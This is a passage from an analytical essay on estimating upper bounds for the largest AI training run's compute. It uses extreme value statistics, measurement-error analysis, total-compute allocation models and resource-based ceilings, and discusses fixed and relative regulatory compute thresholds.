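The usual way to fit a generalised Pareto distribution is maximum likelihood, which picks the shape and scale that make the observed excesses most probable. Drees, Ferreira and de Haan (2004), in *On maximum likelihood estimation of the extreme value index*, proved that the errors in these estimates approach a normal distribution as the sample grows. If k runs exceed the threshold,

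standard error of ξ ≈ (1 + ξ) / √k

With ten runs and a true shape of zero, the standard error is 0.32, and the 95% interval runs from −0.62 to +0.62. For the logarithms of compute, the bottom of that interval means a hard ceiling close to the record, and the top means a tail heavier than any Pareto distribution of compute. (The formula works well on large samples. For the 566 people in Rootzén and Zholud's lifespan study it predicts an interval of ±0.08, and they reported about ±0.09.)

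Return levels also depend on the scale. The variances in *Extremes and Recurrence in Dynamical Systems* (2016) imply that when a fit overestimates the shape, it tends to underestimate the scale, which keeps the average excess roughly right. The table uses the earlier example, in which a fifth of runs exceed 10^25 FLOP and their average excess is 0.4 orders of magnitude. It varies the shape and adjusts the scale to keep that average fixed.

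| Shape ξ | Ceiling (FLOP) | 100-run return level (FLOP) | 1,950-run return level (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.62 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 7.6 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| −0.3 | 5.4 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^26 |
| 0 | none | 1.6 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^27 |
| +0.3 | none | 2.3 × 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^29 |
| +0.62 | none | 2.1 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^34 |

The 100-run return level changes by only a factor of three, because it is just beyond the data, which cover about 50 runs (implied by the ten above the threshold). Uncertainty about the average excess affects this level more. With both parameters uncertain, its standard error is 0.42 orders of magnitude, and its 95% interval is 2.3 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. But a bound with a 5% chance of being exceeded over the next 100 runs requires the 1,950-run level, which varies by more than eight orders of magnitude.

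An analyst could usually rule out the top row, because the largest of ten such runs would typically be about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the supposed ceiling. The other four rows are harder to rule out.

Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, warn that the normal approximation may be poor in small samples and that the estimates can be badly biased. The approximation also requires a shape parameter above −1/2, and this interval extends below that. Belzile and Davison suggest a minimum of about 20 values above the threshold, but even 20 would leave an interval of ±0.44.

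Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 takes 384 runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* reports 53 models released from 2020 to 2023 within an order of magnitude of the largest. At that rate, collecting 384 runs would take 29 years.

### A limit from the two largest runs

A forecaster who believes that a ceiling exists can try to estimate it directly. Beirlant, Kijko and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the maximum possible earthquake magnitude using extreme value methodology*, describe a simple upper limit that Robson and Whitlock derived in 1964. If x₁ is the largest value and x₂ the second largest, then with confidence 1 − α the endpoint is no higher than

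x₁ + ((1 − α)/α) × (x₁ − x₂)

Suppose the values are independent draws from one distribution whose density is still above zero at its endpoint θ. In a large sample, the ratio (θ − x₁)/(θ − x₂) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. It is therefore below 0.95 in 95% of samples, and solving that inequality for θ gives the formula with α = 0.05 and a multiplier of 0.95/0.05, or 19.

The training compute of Grok 4 and Astra differs by roughly a factor of two, or 0.3 orders of magnitude. Applying the formula to the logarithms of training compute gives a 95% limit 5.7 orders of magnitude (19 × 0.3) above the record, or about 4.5 × 10^32 FLOP. Astra's cluster would take about 140,000 years to perform that many operations.

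If the distribution thins out towards its endpoint, the limit is even higher. A more general formula by Cooke replaces the 19 with 1/((1 − α)^ξ − 1), where ξ is the distribution's shape parameter. Robson and Whitlock's version corresponds to a shape of −1. For a shape of −0.2, the 19 becomes 97, which would put the limit 29 orders of magnitude above the record.

Applying the same formula to compute itself, rather than to its logarithm, gives a very different limit. If the second-largest run is half the size of the largest, the limit is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5 times the record, or about 9.5 × 10^27 FLOP. A distribution that stops abruptly on one scale also stops abruptly on the other, so both limits have the same formal justification, yet they differ by a factor of almost 50,000. The formula relies on the density being flat from x₂ to the endpoint. That is a fair approximation only when the top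 values are already close to the endpoint, and nothing suggests that this is true of training runs.

The formula is better suited to earthquake data. Beirlant and colleagues studied 250 earthquakes caused by gas extraction at Groningen in the Netherlands, the largest of magnitude 3.6. They had reason to expect a ceiling because faults have a limited size, and they found no sign that the distribution had changed over time. Nine methods gave estimates of the ceiling between 3.61 and 3.80. The upper limits at 90% confidence ranged from 3.98 to 4.50, with the highest coming from Robson and Whitlock's formula. Since magnitude is a logarithmic scale, an earthquake of 4.50 releases about 22 times as much energy as one of 3.6.

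When Beirlant and colleagues simulated earthquakes with a known ceiling, the wide limit contained it close to 90% of the time, while the narrower extreme value limits missed it more often than they should have. Another method, which assumed a specific distribution of magnitudes, gave no finite limit at 95% confidence.

The absurd result for training runs therefore accurately reflects how little we can learn about an endpoint from two observations. Any much tighter ceiling must rely on additional information or assumptions, such as the number of chips that exist or the shape of the distribution.

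### Older data or more relevant data

Going further back gives more observations, but older runs may follow a different trend. For example, growth might have fallen two years ago from 5× to 3× a year, with yearly maxima scattering around their trend by 0.3 orders of magnitude.

| Years in the fit | Estimated growth a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Last eight | 4.5× | 3.6× to 5.5× |
| Last four | 3.5× | 1.9× to 6.4× |

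The eight-year fit gives a fairly narrow interval that excludes the true rate of 3×. The four-year fit is closer to the true rate, but its interval includes almost every proposed growth rate. Halving the period nearly triples the standard error of the slope, because the error depends on the length of the period as well as the number of points.

Including older data also raised the estimated scatter. In the previous section, the Gumbel scale β was 0.43 for the yearly maxima since 2011 and 0.23 for those since 2018. The larger value puts the 95th percentile of the largest run at 13 times the median, and the smaller puts it at 4 times. With only eight maxima, the standard error of β is about 28%, so part of the difference may be chance.

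Starting around 2018 seems a reasonable compromise for AI, because Epoch AI's tests found the last clear change in frontier growth around then. Epoch AI's list was still likely to be incomplete for 2024, so *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published in April 2025, left that year out. Its fit to 2017 to 2023 used 296 models, but for quantities with only one value a year, it often had just six data points for setting its intervals.

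### How errors inflate the maximum

These intervals all assume that the size of each run is known exactly, but Epoch AI's confidence labels allow for large errors. These errors do not cancel out at the top of a list, because the largest estimate is disproportionately likely to be too high.

Suppose five companies each train a model with exactly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and an outside estimator's errors have a 90% range of a factor of 3 either way. The errors in log10(FLOP) then have a standard deviation of 0.477/1.645 = 0.29. The largest of five independent normal errors averages 1.16 standard deviations above zero, which is 0.34 orders of magnitude. The estimator would typically report a record of about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twice the size of any actual run.

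The effect is smaller when the runs' true sizes differ, because errors are then less likely to determine which run has the largest estimate. The table compares the five equal runs with the earlier example of 50 runs whose log sizes have a standard deviation of 1.

| 90% error range | Five equal runs: largest estimate ÷ true size | Fifty runs: largest estimate ÷ true maximum | Fifty runs: largest estimate ÷ that run's true size |
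|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 ("Confident") | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Factor of 10 ("Likely") | 5.1 | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| Factor of 31 ("Speculative") | 11 | 6.1 | 23 |

The last two columns differ because the run with the largest estimate is often not the largest run. The figures assume independent errors. If an estimator instead makes the same error in utilisation for every run, the estimates stay in the same order, but they all shift together, and so does every bound built on them.

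Errors affect the endpoint formula even more because it multiplies the logarithmic gap between two estimates by 19. With Grok 4 fixed at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, varying Astra's estimate across its plausible range, from 5.8 × 10^26 to 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP, moves the 95% limit from about 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP.

#### Doubtful and missing entries

Biologists who estimate when a species died out also work from records of uneven quality. *Inferring species extinction from sighting data* describes a method by Brook and colleagues that repeatedly samples sightings from the record and estimates an extinction date from each sample. Each sighting's chance of being included equals its reliability, so the spread of the dates reflects doubts about the sightings. Solow objected that the estimated date would be too late when reliability ratings were high. Defenders replied that Brook and colleagues had only meant to prepare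 the data for other methods.

For training runs, the uncertainty is usually about how much compute a run used, so it makes more sense to redraw each run's compute from its error range. But the published estimates already contain error that inflates the maximum, and redrawing adds more error, which inflates it further. A forecaster should pull uncertain estimates towards the average for their date before redrawing. In the example with 50 runs, an estimate labelled "Likely" that is 100 times the average should come down by a factor of about 3.5.

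Missing runs lower the observed maximum instead. According to Epoch AI, 70 notable models released in 2023 came from new training runs, and only 44 of them have a known compute figure. If the figures were missing at random, there would be a 37% chance that the largest run was among the other 26, but they probably aren't. Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP has no compute figure for eight of them, all from OpenAI or Google, which have enough chips for very large runs. Epoch AI also found 22 other models that might exceed that threshold.

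Epoch AI expects the largest models at any given time to be publicly known, so completely hidden runs are a smaller concern than published models without compute figures. Models added to the data late matter most for the latest year. The number of notable models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021, and Epoch AI thinks this is mostly because of gaps in its data. There is no reason to expect the errors from missing runs and overestimated runs to cancel out.

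#### Several models from one developer

The limit from the endpoint formula can change greatly when observations are not independent. Just before Astra came out, the two largest known runs were Grok 4, at 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, both from xAI. The small gap between them puts the 95% limit at only 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, five times the record. But xAI used a model of the same size for both, and Grok 4 may be largely Grok 3 with more training. If they count as one run, the next largest in Epoch AI's figures is Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, and the limit rises to about ten orders of magnitude above the record.

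Only 12 developers produced the 33 models in Epoch AI's list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic produced 19 of them. If the sizes of models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.5, the 33 models provide about as much information about the average size as 12 independent models would. The 0.5 is a guess, but a correlation of zero is much less plausible.

### What the remedies assume

#### Informative priors

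A Bayesian forecaster can start with a range of plausible values for the shape parameter and use the data to narrow it. Beirlant and colleagues recommend this where good independent information exists. For the logarithms of compute, a prior centred on zero or just below it is easy to defend, because log-normal and Pareto distributions of compute both imply values there.

Suppose the prior for the shape has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, and ten runs also give an estimate of zero, with a standard error of 0.32. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives a combined standard deviation of 0.095. The 95% interval for the shape is then ±0.19, and the 1,950-run return level in the first example ranges from 5 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^28 FLOP. These intervals are much narrower than they would be without the prior, but the prior supplies 91% of the information, so ten runs will not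 correct it if it is wrong.

#### Pooling across developers

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI as the largest frontier developers. If each had four runs above the threshold, the standard error of the shape would be about 0.5 in a separate fit for each developer and 0.22 in a single fit to all 20 runs. Pooling developers also narrows estimates of growth rates. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate was 4× to 63× a year for OpenAI's flagship models alone, compared with 3× to 7× for the top ten language models.

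The method assumes that all developers share the same tail and make independent choices. Neither assumption is quite true, since developers buy similar chips and watch one another. The method also works least well for the maximum, which often comes from a developer that differs from the rest. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 were both released in February 2025, but Grok 3 used about seven times as much compute. A hierarchical model can let developers differ while pulling each one towards the average, but the size of those differences must then be estimated from only five developers.

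#### The top few runs of each year

A forecaster can keep the r largest runs of each year instead of only the largest. Belzile and Davison give the joint distribution of these values. In the Gumbel case, one can use it to estimate β as the average amount by which the r largest logarithms exceed the next largest.

Among 2025 releases up to July, the five largest with published estimates were Grok 4, Grok 3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The first four are on average 0.64 orders of magnitude above the fifth, so the estimate of β is 0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 2.3. This estimate is higher than both estimates from the yearly maxima, though its interval includes the larger of the two. The calculation omits OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for lack of figures, and both Claude figures are speculative.

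Using the four largest runs from each of six years would reduce the standard error of β to about 20%, compared with 32% from the six yearly maxima alone. This gain is useful, but it requires the fourth-largest run to follow the same tail as the largest. That might be true for a group of similar companies, but it would not be if one company were far ahead of several followers.

#### Expert judgement

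Experts can consider planned data centres and budgets that have not yet produced a model. In March 2025, Epoch AI asked 13 of its staff to forecast investment in the largest training run of 2028 and the number of models near the largest run in 2027. The average forecasts roughly matched the paths Epoch AI had chosen for its projections. The match provides little independent support, because the forecasters were colleagues using the same data and their forecasts helped to shape the projections. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average of their 13 forecasts is about as reliable as the average of 1.6 independent ones.

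At Groningen, an expert workshop in 2016 put the maximum earthquake magnitude between 3.8 and 5.0, while the highest of the nine statistical estimates was 3.8. Earlier official estimates had risen from 3.3 in 1995 to 3.9 in 2004, and the 2012 earthquake exceeded the 1995 estimate. Experts are most useful when they know of a mechanism that the sample does not yet reflect, but they can also be anchored to the current record.

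#### Backtesting

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* tested its method on data from 2020 to 2023. All 24 observed counts fell within its 90% intervals, but data from the same years had helped set the method's parameters, so the test was not a true forecast. The paper predicted that there would be between 0 and 5 models above 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026, with a median of 2. The forecast holds whether or not Astra passed that level. Epoch AI reports that its projections were fairly accurate in backtests over up to five years.

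A proper backtest uses only data that were available at the time of the forecast, which excludes compute figures that researchers added or revised later. Its results apply to the coming years only if those years resemble the test years. Even then, yearly maximums provide very few tests. If a yearly bound had held 15 times out of 15, its true failure rate could still be as high as 18% at 95% confidence. Showing that the bound fails no more than 5% of the time, at the same confidence level, would take 59 successes in a row.

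## Can the largest run be derived from the total compute spent on training?

Few training runs are close to the largest in size, but there is much more data on the total computing power AI companies use. Chipmakers report their sales, and the total across many buyers changes more smoothly than any one company's plans. A forecaster could therefore project the total and then estimate the largest run's share of it.

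In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning derived the largest run from total training compute as an intermediate step in estimating how many models governments would have to regulate. They considered fitting a standard distribution to past model sizes, but it was unclear which one, if any, fitted well. They expected total compute to be a strong constraint and fairly simple to forecast.

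### From total compute to individual runs

Their calculation has four steps, which they repeated 1,000 times with random draws for the uncertain numbers:

1. Project all the compute used for AI, including experiments and serving customers. The median growth rate is 4.1× a year.
2. Assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. Draw the largest model share from a range of 5% to 50%. This is the largest run's training compute divided by the training compute of all models released that year.
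4. Divide the training compute among runs of different sizes, measured relative to the largest, using the pattern of past years.

The growth rate of 4.1× a year is a weighted average of two estimates. The total training compute of the models in Epoch AI's dataset grew 6.3× a year from 2017 to 2023. Romeo Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of future AI development, puts growth at 3.4× a year. Dean expected 1.35× from more chips, 1.65× from more efficient chips and 1.5× from companies putting more of their chips to work on AI. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times the weight of the historical one, a weighting they call subjective.

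The 40% also comes from Dean, who expected the share to fall to 20% by the end of 2027 as companies used more compute to run their models. Kumar and Manning thought this was aggressive and assumed it would fall only to 30%.

One can reproduce their median forecast by hand. They put the training compute of all models released in 2023 at 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP. The totals below come from multiplying this by 4.1 for each later year, and by a further 3/4 in 2027 for the drop from 40% to 30%. The median share is 15.8%, the geometric mean of 5% and 50%. The hand-calculated counts use a formula derived in the next subsection.

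| Year | Training compute of all released models (FLOP) | Largest run at a 15.8% share (FLOP) | Models above 10^26 by year's end, by hand | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.3 × 10^27 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 8 | 7 |
| 2026 | 9.3 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 25 | 24 |
| 2027 | 2.9 × 10^28 | 4.5 × 10^27 | 49 | 47 |
| 2028 | 1.2 × 10^29 | 1.9 × 10^28 | 82 | 81 |

So far, these values have predicted the largest run reasonably well. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, was 40% above the value for 2025. The central estimate for Astra, 9 × 10^26 FLOP, is 40% below the value for 2026, but that value is within Astra's plausible range.

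The 40% training share doesn't affect the hand calculation until it changes. The starting total for 2023 is already training compute, so dividing it by 40% to get all AI compute and then multiplying by 40% cancel out.

### How the allocation rule divides the total

To see how developers had divided their training compute in the past, Kumar and Manning expressed the size of each run as a fraction m of that year's largest. They then calculated A(m), the share of the year's training compute that went to runs of size m or smaller. With both axes on a logarithmic scale, the points for each year from 2017 to 2023 fell close to a straight line. The line has to pass through A(1) = 1, because no run is larger than the largest, so only its slope k is free:

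A(m) = m^k

The fitted slopes were between about 0.9 and 1.1. With a slope of k = 1, runs that use up to a tenth as much compute as the largest run together account for 10% of total training compute, and larger runs account for the other 90%.

The rule also determines how many runs there are of each size. Let T be the year's total training compute and L the largest model share, so that the largest run uses L × T. The runs with relative sizes between m and m + dm together use the share A′(m)dm of the total, which is T × k × m^(k−1) × dm. Each of them uses m × L × T. Dividing one by the other gives

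number of runs between m and m + dm = (k/L) × m^(k−2) × dm

The total T has cancelled out. At k = 1, adding up the runs between relative sizes a and b gives (1/L) × ln(b/a), so every factor of ten in size contains the same number of runs:

runs per factor of ten = ln(10)/L ≈ 2.3/L

The next table shows the share of compute in each size range, taken from Kumar and Manning, and the number of runs this implies if the largest model share is 15.8%.

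| Slope k | Within a factor of 10 of the largest | 10 to 100 times smaller | 100 to 1,000 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68%, 14 runs | 22%, 43 runs | 6.8%, 137 runs |
| 0.9 | 87%, 15 runs | 11%, 19 runs | 1.4%, 23 runs |
| 1.0 | 90%, 15 runs | 9%, 15 runs | 0.9%, 15 runs |
| 1.1 | 92%, 14 runs | 7.3%, 11 runs | 0.58%, 9 runs |

The slope matters a lot for small runs but hardly at all for runs close in size to the largest. Kumar and Manning suggest slopes well below 1 as a possible correction for small models, which Epoch AI's dataset often leaves out. With slopes between 0.5 and 0.7, their median estimate of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 rises from 165 to 359.

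For each year from 2025 to 2028, their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models within one order of magnitude of the largest, and the formula gives 14.6. Within half an order of magnitude, they forecast 6 to 8, and the formula gives 7.3. The width of their forecast also comes almost entirely from the share, L. About 90% of their draws of L are between 7%, which gives 34 models, and 37%, which gives 6. Their published 90% intervals have a lower end of 6 or 7 models and an upper end of 25 to 35, depending on the year.

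The rule has only one adjustable slope, but it agrees fairly well with past years when given the largest model's actual share of each year's training compute. GPT-3 took 46% of the training compute of models released in 2020, which implies 5 models within a factor of ten of it, and there were 7. Minerva, a Google model, took 15% in 2022, which implies 15 models, and there were 16. Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 37% in 2023, which implies 6, but there were 11.

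The smooth curve works less well at the very top, the part that matters most for a bound, because it doesn't allow for one company pulling well ahead of the rest. If the largest run uses a share L of the total compute, all the others together use 1 − L. At k = 1, the second-largest run must be 1 − L times the size of the largest, or 63% for 2023. The second-largest estimate in Epoch AI's list for that year is GPT-4 Turbo, at 44% of Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

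### The maximum is an input

The whole method reduces, for the largest run, to one multiplication:

largest run = total AI compute × share used to train released models × largest model share

The slope k doesn't appear in it, and neither does the size of any other run. The allocation rule describes how the other runs are spread below a maximum that someone has to choose first. Even if a forecaster knew the total exactly, a share between 5% and 50% would leave the largest run uncertain by a factor of ten. For 2026, the hand calculation gives a range of 4.7 × 10^26 to 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP.

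The largest run's past shares of total training compute do not narrow the estimate much. Kumar and Manning report shares ranging from about 10% in 2024 to 46% in 2020, with no steady trend. They interpret the share as a measure of how concentrated the industry is. At 50%, at most two developers can train a model of the largest size, while at 5% there is enough compute for 20. They expected the share to fall because newcomers such as xAI and Mistral had joined the established companies. They therefore gave low values more weight for 2025 to 2028 than they had when testing the method on earlier years.

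They also ran the forecast without that adjustment, treating every share from 5% to 50% as equally likely. The median share is then 27.5%, which raises the largest run of 2026 in the hand calculation from 1.5 × 10^27 to 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP. But their median count of models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026 falls only from 24 to 21. A larger share makes the top runs bigger but leaves compute for fewer of them, and the two effects nearly cancel. A count forecast can therefore be accurate even when its assumption about the largest run is badly wrong, so its accuracy is poor evidence for a bound on that run.

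One could perhaps predict the share, L, from a forecast of how many models will be within a factor of ten of the largest, since that number is about 2.3/L. Epoch AI's median scenario for 2030 has 11 such models, which implies a share of 21%. This agrees with its separate report that total training compute in that scenario is about five times the largest run, a share of 20%. But the number of companies near the frontier is no easier to forecast than the share. Epoch AI's low and high scenarios have 3 and 56 models near the frontier, which would mean shares of 77% and 4%.

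The largest run's share of total training compute is hard to measure even after the fact. Published estimates for models released in 2025 up to July, when Grok 4 came out, total about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, of which Grok 4 accounts for 39%. If Grok 4 was largely Grok 3 with further training, the compute they share should count only once, and Grok 4's share rises to 62%. Its share of the projected total for the whole year is only 22%. Compute figures are missing for several large models, so it isn't possible to tell which of these percentages is closest to the true share.

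Kumar and Manning also left out the cases that matter most for an upper bound. In 2018 a single image-recognition model took about 78% of the training compute in the dataset, and they discounted it as an outlier. They also removed the AlphaGo systems. AlphaGo Zero used more than 100 times as much compute as the largest of the other models from 2017, so with it included, the AlphaGo systems together would account for close to 100% of that year's training compute. These exclusions are sensible for forecasting how many models a regulator will face in a typical year, but an upper bound has to allow for unusual years. The total alone limits the largest run only to a 100% share, which for 2026 is 9.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

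### Does more compute mean a larger top run?

OpenAI is the best case for testing the link, because it has disclosed the electrical power of its computing fleet at the end of each of three consecutive years. From these figures, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025. That is growth of 4.1× a year, the same as the median rate Kumar and Manning had assumed for AI as a whole.

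OpenAI's largest training run did not grow in step with its spending on compute. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used only about three times as much training compute as GPT-4 had used two years earlier. Later that year GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Epoch AI thinks a larger run would have taken too long given the pressure from competitors. It expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5 once the company had worked out how to scale up the later phases of training. Astra used about 14 times as much compute as GPT-4.5.

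Astra's 9 × 10^26 operations were still only 4% of the roughly 2.2 × 10^28 that the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could perform in a year at 40% utilisation. If OpenAI had put 8% of its capacity into the run, the record would have been twice as high, with no change in total compute.

Growth of 4.1× a year looks a little fast for the industry as a whole. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3× a year since 2022. At that rate and a 15.8% share, the largest run of 2026 would be 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP, much closer to Astra than the original value. But the largest run of 2025 would be 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, less than half the size of Grok 4. At the historical rate of 6.3×, the largest run of 2026 would be 5.3 × 10^27 FLOP, about six times Astra.

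The assumption that 40% of AI compute goes to training released models is much too high, at least for the leading developers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about equally between R&D and serving customers, and that in 2024 most of its R&D compute went to experiments. If that pattern held in 2025, final training runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute.

The five largest frontier developers together used the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. Running for a year at 40% utilisation, those chips would perform about 7.7 × 10^28 operations, but the projected training total for 2026 is only 12% of that. Applying the same 40% to a count of the world's chips will therefore overestimate both the training total and the largest run several times over. The forecast avoids this error because it starts from known training runs, where the 40% cancels out.

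Estimates of the share of compute that goes to training differ widely. GATE, an economic model of AI by Epoch AI, allocates 90% of compute to training in 2025 and 70% from 2026, possibly because these figures include experiments. When Kumar and Manning used those percentages in their forecast, the median number of models above 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026 rose from 2 to 4.

### The forecasts against current counts

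The main forecasts count all models released by the end of each year. Each cell gives the median and the 90% interval.

| Training compute | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
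| Above 10^28 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 3 (0–8) |

The 2020 to 2023 test that Kumar and Manning cite as evidence for these intervals was easier to pass than it looks. Four of the 24 results were counts of zero that the method forecast with no uncertainty, such as the number of models above 10^25 FLOP before 2023. Where the count was less obvious, the median forecast could be far off. For 2021, the method gave a median of 9 models within one order of magnitude of the largest, but there were 19.

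The forecast for 2025 seems to have been accurate for the lower threshold. By the middle of that year, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 that might qualify. By July, only three models had published estimates above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4), a count that just reaches the lower end of the interval forecast for the end of the year.

There is no complete count of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP as of late 2026. Including Astra, four models have estimates above that level. The forecast was 12 to 38, but the shortfall is probably due to developers keeping their training compute secret. At 40% utilisation, even the smallest of the five developers' fleets at the end of 2025 could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in under five days, so it would be surprising if they had released only a handful of models that size since then. Astra is the only publicly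 known model that may exceed 10^27 FLOP.

These counts also imply an upper bound on the largest run. At least 95% of the simulations had no model above 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2027, so 10^28 FLOP could serve as a 95% bound for that year. At least 95% had none above 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2028.

That bound depends on the assumptions, though. The 95th percentile for 2027 rises to 1 model above 10^28 FLOP if all shares from 5% to 50% are treated as equally likely, to 2 if the historical growth rate gets half the weight instead of a quarter, and to 4 with the percentages from GATE. The bound of 10^29 for 2028 holds in every variation that Kumar and Manning published, but it is also about 110 times Astra's training compute.

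### Fixed and relative thresholds

Regulators mostly use fixed thresholds for training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

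In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend such thresholds as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Developers can calculate a model's training compute before they train it, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check the figure. But compute is only a rough guide to risk, so Heim and Koessler would choose safety measures based on tests of what each model can do.

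A fixed threshold covers more new models every year. If the largest run uses M and the threshold is b, the allocation rule with k = 1 gives (1/L) × ln(M/b) new models above the threshold in a year. When M grows 4.1× a year, the logarithm rises by 1.4 a year, so with a share L of 15.8%, each year adds about 9 more models than the year before. The published medians fit this well, with 22 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The cumulative count therefore grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially.

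A law could cover more or fewer models than estimated. Kumar and Manning note that the EU rules do not apply to models available only outside the EU, such as in China, and may not apply to image and video generators. But companies that modify someone else's model might also have to comply.

The alternative is to set the threshold relative to the largest run. In Kumar and Manning's version, a regulator would note the largest existing model at the start of a three-month period. Any model trained in that period would face extra requirements if it used at least a tenth as much compute. The expected number of models stays at about 15 a year however fast compute grows, because 2.3/L doesn't depend on total compute. An agency could plan its staffing around that number as long as the largest model's share of training compute stays near 16%. If one company pulled far ahead and took half of all training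 compute, the number would drop to about 5, and rivals could escape the requirements without changing their own models.

The choice between an absolute and a relative threshold depends partly on whether the danger comes from the amount of compute itself or from being ahead of everyone else. Algorithmic progress makes this choice more important. Estimates collected by Epoch AI suggest that it reduces the compute needed for a given level of capability by between 1.8× and 5.3× a year. If the true figure is 3× and the largest run grows 4× a year, a model that just meets the relative threshold today could be matched a year later by one trained with a twelfth of the compute needed to meet the new threshold.

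Heim and Koessler see better algorithms as a reason to lower thresholds. They also see reason to raise thresholds if evidence shows that the covered models pose little risk, or if falling costs bring smaller companies under rules meant for the richest ones.

Regulators also have to decide which compute counts. The EU AI Act's preamble counts the compute used for everything that improves a model before release, such as finetuning and generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because finetuning usually added about 1%, and at most about 14%, in the large models they knew of. That argument has weakened since developers began to use comparable amounts of compute for reinforcement learning and pretraining. If the two phases use equal amounts, counting only pretraining halves the official size of the run.

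If a threshold is set as a fraction of the largest training run, uncertainty about that run's size makes the threshold uncertain too, a problem that a fixed threshold avoids. Before Astra, a threshold at a tenth of the record would have been 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Astra's central estimate raises it to 9 × 10^25, but the plausible range for Astra's compute puts the threshold anywhere from 5.8 × 10^25 to 2.6 × 10^26. The developer of a new model trained with as much compute as Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, could not tell whether the model was covered without knowing Astra's actual training compute, which only OpenAI knows.

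## What ceilings do money, chips, power and time impose?

Dividing up total compute leaves the largest run's share as a number that the forecaster has to choose. Epoch AI's model of May 2025, which produced its count forecasts, instead builds the largest run from the resources that go into it:

largest run = hardware spending × performance per dollar × utilisation × duration

Hardware spending is the full purchase price of the cluster, including servers, switches and cables, even though the developer can keep using it after the run. Performance per dollar is the cluster's peak speed divided by that price.

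For the start of 2025, Epoch AI put spending at about $3 billion. An H100 with its share of the servers and networking cost between $24,000 and $48,000, so $35,000 is a fair middle value. With a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, 40% utilisation and a run of 100 days, the calculation is:

$3 billion / $35,000 ≈ 86,000 chips

86,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

Training Grok 3, released that February, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the cluster behind it cost $4 billion. Putting that cost into the formula gives 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the formula works tolerably in this case, where most inputs are known. It is much less precise when they aren't. Epoch AI allows for utilisation between 20% and 60% and for either 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. Depending on these assumptions, the same $3 billion buys anything from 1.1 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

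### Three scenarios for 2030

In Epoch AI's median scenario, spending grows about 3× a year, performance per dollar 1.3× and duration 1.13×, while utilisation stays constant. Multiplying these gives growth in training compute of 4.4× a year. Epoch AI states 4.6×, and rounding can explain the difference. The agreement isn't evidence for the model, because Epoch AI calculated its spending trend by dividing growth in training compute by growth in the other two inputs.

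The dollar figures for 2030 are harder to reconcile with 4.6×. Spending that grows 3× a year from $3 billion reaches about $730 billion after five years, but the median scenario has $200 billion. The table shows the growth that each scenario's endpoint implies, using the median values for performance per dollar and duration in every scenario.

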